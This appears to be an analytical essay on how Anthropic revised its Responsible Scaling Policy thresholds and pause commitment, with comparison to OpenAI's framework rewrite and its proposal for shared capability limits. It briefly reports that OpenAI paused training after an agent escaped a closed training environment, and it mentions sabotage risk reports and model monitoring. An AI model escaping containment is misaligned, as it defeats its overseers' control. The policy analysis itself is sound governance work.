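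Anthropic supported its case with a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop high-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says ASL-4 security corresponded to SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgment about SL5 is therefore weaker evidence about ASL-4 than it first appears. The claim that ASL-4 was out of reach rests mainly on Karnofsky's estimate of how long it would take to achieve.

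Anthropic had once promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. In March 2025, it replaced that promise with a looser one, to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The original promise did not cover the ASL-4 safeguards, so keeping it might not have revealed how expensive ASL-4 would be. Since 2026, Anthropic has used the term ASL only for protections it already has. It never defined ASL-4 in full because it considers lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid".

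### How an unreachable target affected the company

The ASL-3 deadline had given Anthropic's staff a clear goal, but Karnofsky writes that work on ASL-4 lacked that urgency and focus. Teams could gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the company would not have to meet the requirement soon. On his account, the ASL-4 threshold prompted much less preparation than the ASL-3 threshold, even though it should have prompted the most because its safeguards were furthest from ready.

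The prospect of a pause also made Karnofsky feel pressure to conclude that models were below these thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he saw little public benefit in it. He felt the same pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

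The admission that risk assessors felt this pressure is more credible than Karnofsky's assurance that it did no harm. Few companies would want the public to know about such pressure, although the admission did help Karnofsky argue for the rewrite. The assurance is more convenient for Anthropic, and people under pressure are badly placed to judge how it affects them.

### Ruling out AI R&D-4

The best-documented close call involved a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written "affirmative case" about the risks from a model with goals of its own.

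Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 below this threshold in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 below it in February 2026. In its reports on both models, it warned that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

In May 2025, doubt about Opus 4's biology capabilities was enough for Anthropic to activate ASL-3. Had it been equally cautious about research ability, it might have had to treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed AI R&D-4. It decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but did some of the extra work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That report probably contained much of what an affirmative case would have.

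AI R&D-4 is therefore an imperfect test of Karnofsky's assurance. Anthropic made a debatable decision in its own favour, but the opposite decision would have placed little burden on it. The pressure he describes came from thresholds that could have stopped development. Two weeks after Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, it removed the threshold from its policy.

### Version 3.0

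Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
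|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about SL4 |
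| Automated research and development | Exploratory security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review | Security at about SL4, protection even against malicious insiders, and evidence that models do not have dangerous goals |

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

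Anthropic deserves some credit for refusing to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, because an easy definition would have preserved its perfect record and hidden the retreat. Yet it moved the safeguards it thought it could not achieve alone into a column that does not bind it, and its own obligations for novel weapons are now close to what it already does for known ones.

The company also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades in public. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky says that for each goal, the drafters asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. Critics had suspected that companies chose their original thresholds in much the same way. A doable goal can still lead to work that would not otherwise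 have happened, but to judge whether it did, outsiders again need to know what the company would have done without the goal.

The first results don't settle that. Anthropic had met its goal of launching the exploratory security projects by 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, so that goal can't have been very demanding. A goal it set in February seems harder: to develop a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would match all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. By its own assessment, Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

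### A threshold met after the pause had gone

Anthropic has published four smaller revisions since February 2026, three of which changed a threshold. In May, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons. The February wording required a model to give significant help to a team with, for example, expert backing and moderate resources. The May wording, the CB-2 test, requires a model to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. That is a harder test of ability, but Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. In June, it judged Mythos 5 to be below the new threshold.

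The threshold for automated research has changed more often. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously used this test for AI R&D-5. In April, the company clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. This is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

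Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

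The July version also settled a disputed case in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, but AI kept it at that usual speed. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

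METR later used private data to check Anthropic's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". If Anthropic was reluctant to declare a crossing in July, the old pause commitment could not have been the reason, because it was no longer in force. The threshold may be hard to apply, or the company may have had other reasons to prefer a later date.

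Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

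This sequence is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that the penalty had distorted the assessments. Without an automatic pause, Anthropic was willing to announce a threshold crossing based on a forecast. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose a crossing, so the new policy may not fully explain the announcement.

It is also good evidence for the critics. If the threshold is roughly the old AI R&D-5, Anthropic removed the pause less than nine months before it would have applied. Anthropic had also already acted on two of the plans now attached to the threshold when it announced the crossing. It had started the exploratory security projects in the spring and had reached its goal for finding jailbreaks a month before the announcement.

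### How revisions change the record

Suppose a company sets ten thresholds and will have safeguards ready in time for only six of them. If it keeps all ten, the other four will each force a delay when a model reaches them. If it revises three of those four before a model reaches them, outsiders will see seven of the original thresholds activated, with only one delay. They might conclude that the company had set its thresholds where it already planned to act, although it originally set four of the ten at points its models would reach before the safeguards were ready.

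This selection argument applies closely to Anthropic, which often changed demanding requirements shortly before they would have mattered:

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | Anthropic had not yet found a model that reached the trigger |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Opus 4 needed ASL-3 eight days later |
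| February 2026 | AI R&D-4, ASL-4 and the implied pause removed | Anthropic met a threshold similar to AI R&D-5 in November |
| May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below it in June |

The changes may still have been justified. Companies learn most about a threshold when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster just before a crossing. The table also leaves out changes that made a threshold stricter, such as the 2024 requirement that Anthropic act when it cannot rule out a crossing. But the clustering means that Anthropic's record of on-time activations is very weak evidence about its original policy.

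The revisions also count against one version of the critics' suspicion. A company doesn't need to rewrite a requirement it was going to meet anyway or feels free to ignore. Anthropic went to a lot of trouble to remove the higher requirements, which suggests that it had not set them to match its plans and that people inside it took them seriously. Over time, however, Anthropic kept mainly the obligations it could meet.

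### Was the rewrite justified?

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. He cites the year the rewrite took in reply to people who think the company can change its policy whenever it likes. The long process makes it unlikely that Anthropic rewrote the policy so that a particular launch could go ahead. But it also means that Karnofsky, whose main job was the policy, opposed an automatic pause throughout the year in which the company still appeared to promise one. If other senior people agreed with him, the threat of a pause was weaker than the policy's text implied.

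He also argues that waiting to change the rule until a model crossed the threshold would have been worse, because it would have taught other companies that such promises last only until they become inconvenient. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff would have been working to two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make the risk very low. He compares the new goals to that of a runner who trains to beat a personal best and ends up faster than one who aims for the world record.

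Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. But they worry that releasing a dangerous model has become easier. A company would have faced intense scrutiny for breaking a promise to pause, but it would probably face less for publishing a report that admits to unacceptable risk and explains why it is going ahead.

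They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept without its rivals' help, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement for board approval of models above a certain level of ability. This is a strong objection, because the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left out measures that would have placed little burden on it.

Other critics are harsher. Nine days after Anthropic declared the research threshold met, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute called the race "reckless". The threshold is meant to detect the same danger. Under the old policy, the finding of 10 November would probably have forced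 Anthropic to stop, claim an exception or rewrite the rule in public.

Critics can also question whether the only alternative was a pause lasting years. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends limited pauses in which a company stops work on more capable models on its own terms, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Karnofsky accepts that a pause might be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could specify them reliably in advance. He wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra six months later is some evidence against that prediction, though it lasted only weeks, which would not have been long enough to build ASL-4 security.

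### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old policy never bound it absolutely. Williams and Freund trace an exception to 2023, when the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic needed only to find that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It could then lower its own safeguards while making a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. OpenAI's clause is similar but applies only after a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections.

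Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could lower if its rivals did not match them. It now begins with less demanding ones and has promised to go further in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
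| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that meets the threshold for automated research, so the first two promises could soon matter. But both depend on evidence about competitors that companies rarely have. Karnofsky admits it is very hard to know what protections competitors use or what their unreleased models can do. He expects this part of the policy, as written, to do little good or harm.

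Promises of this kind can leave companies where they started, so the starting point matters. Suppose two companies each promise strong safeguards as long as the other has them. If both start with strong safeguards, neither has grounds to weaken them, but if both start with weak ones, they can keep them indefinitely without breaking their promises. Irving raises a related problem with conditional pauses, which require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do. He doubts that companies tend to do that.

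### OpenAI's rewrite and the case for shared limits

OpenAI is also replacing its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it announced that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, is the clearest sign of the company's direction. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". This rule would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had been found to cross a threshold, so a company could not avoid it by judging its model to be just below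 one. Its force would depend on who decides whether the documents are good enough. If OpenAI drops the clause that requires it to halt development of a Critical model, Astra may be the only model it ever applied to.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for all frontier developers to share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

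A shared limit would address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning the pause. A company that waits alone for a safeguard that is three months late falls three months behind its rivals. If they all had to wait at the same point, each would lose three months of sales from its next model but keep its place. Companies would then have less reason to rewrite a threshold just before it applied to them. OpenAI has waited alone. It reported that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

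In October, Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies would have less room to argue about whether a model had passed a numerical limit, but someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and deciding that would require much of the same judgment that made the old thresholds so flexible.

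Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. The penalty matters most if the limits are meant to hold back companies that would rather continue. As in Downs and colleagues' tariff example, limits that demand more need heavier penalties. Without a penalty, companies would have the strongest reasons to break or renegotiate the limits that required them to wait.
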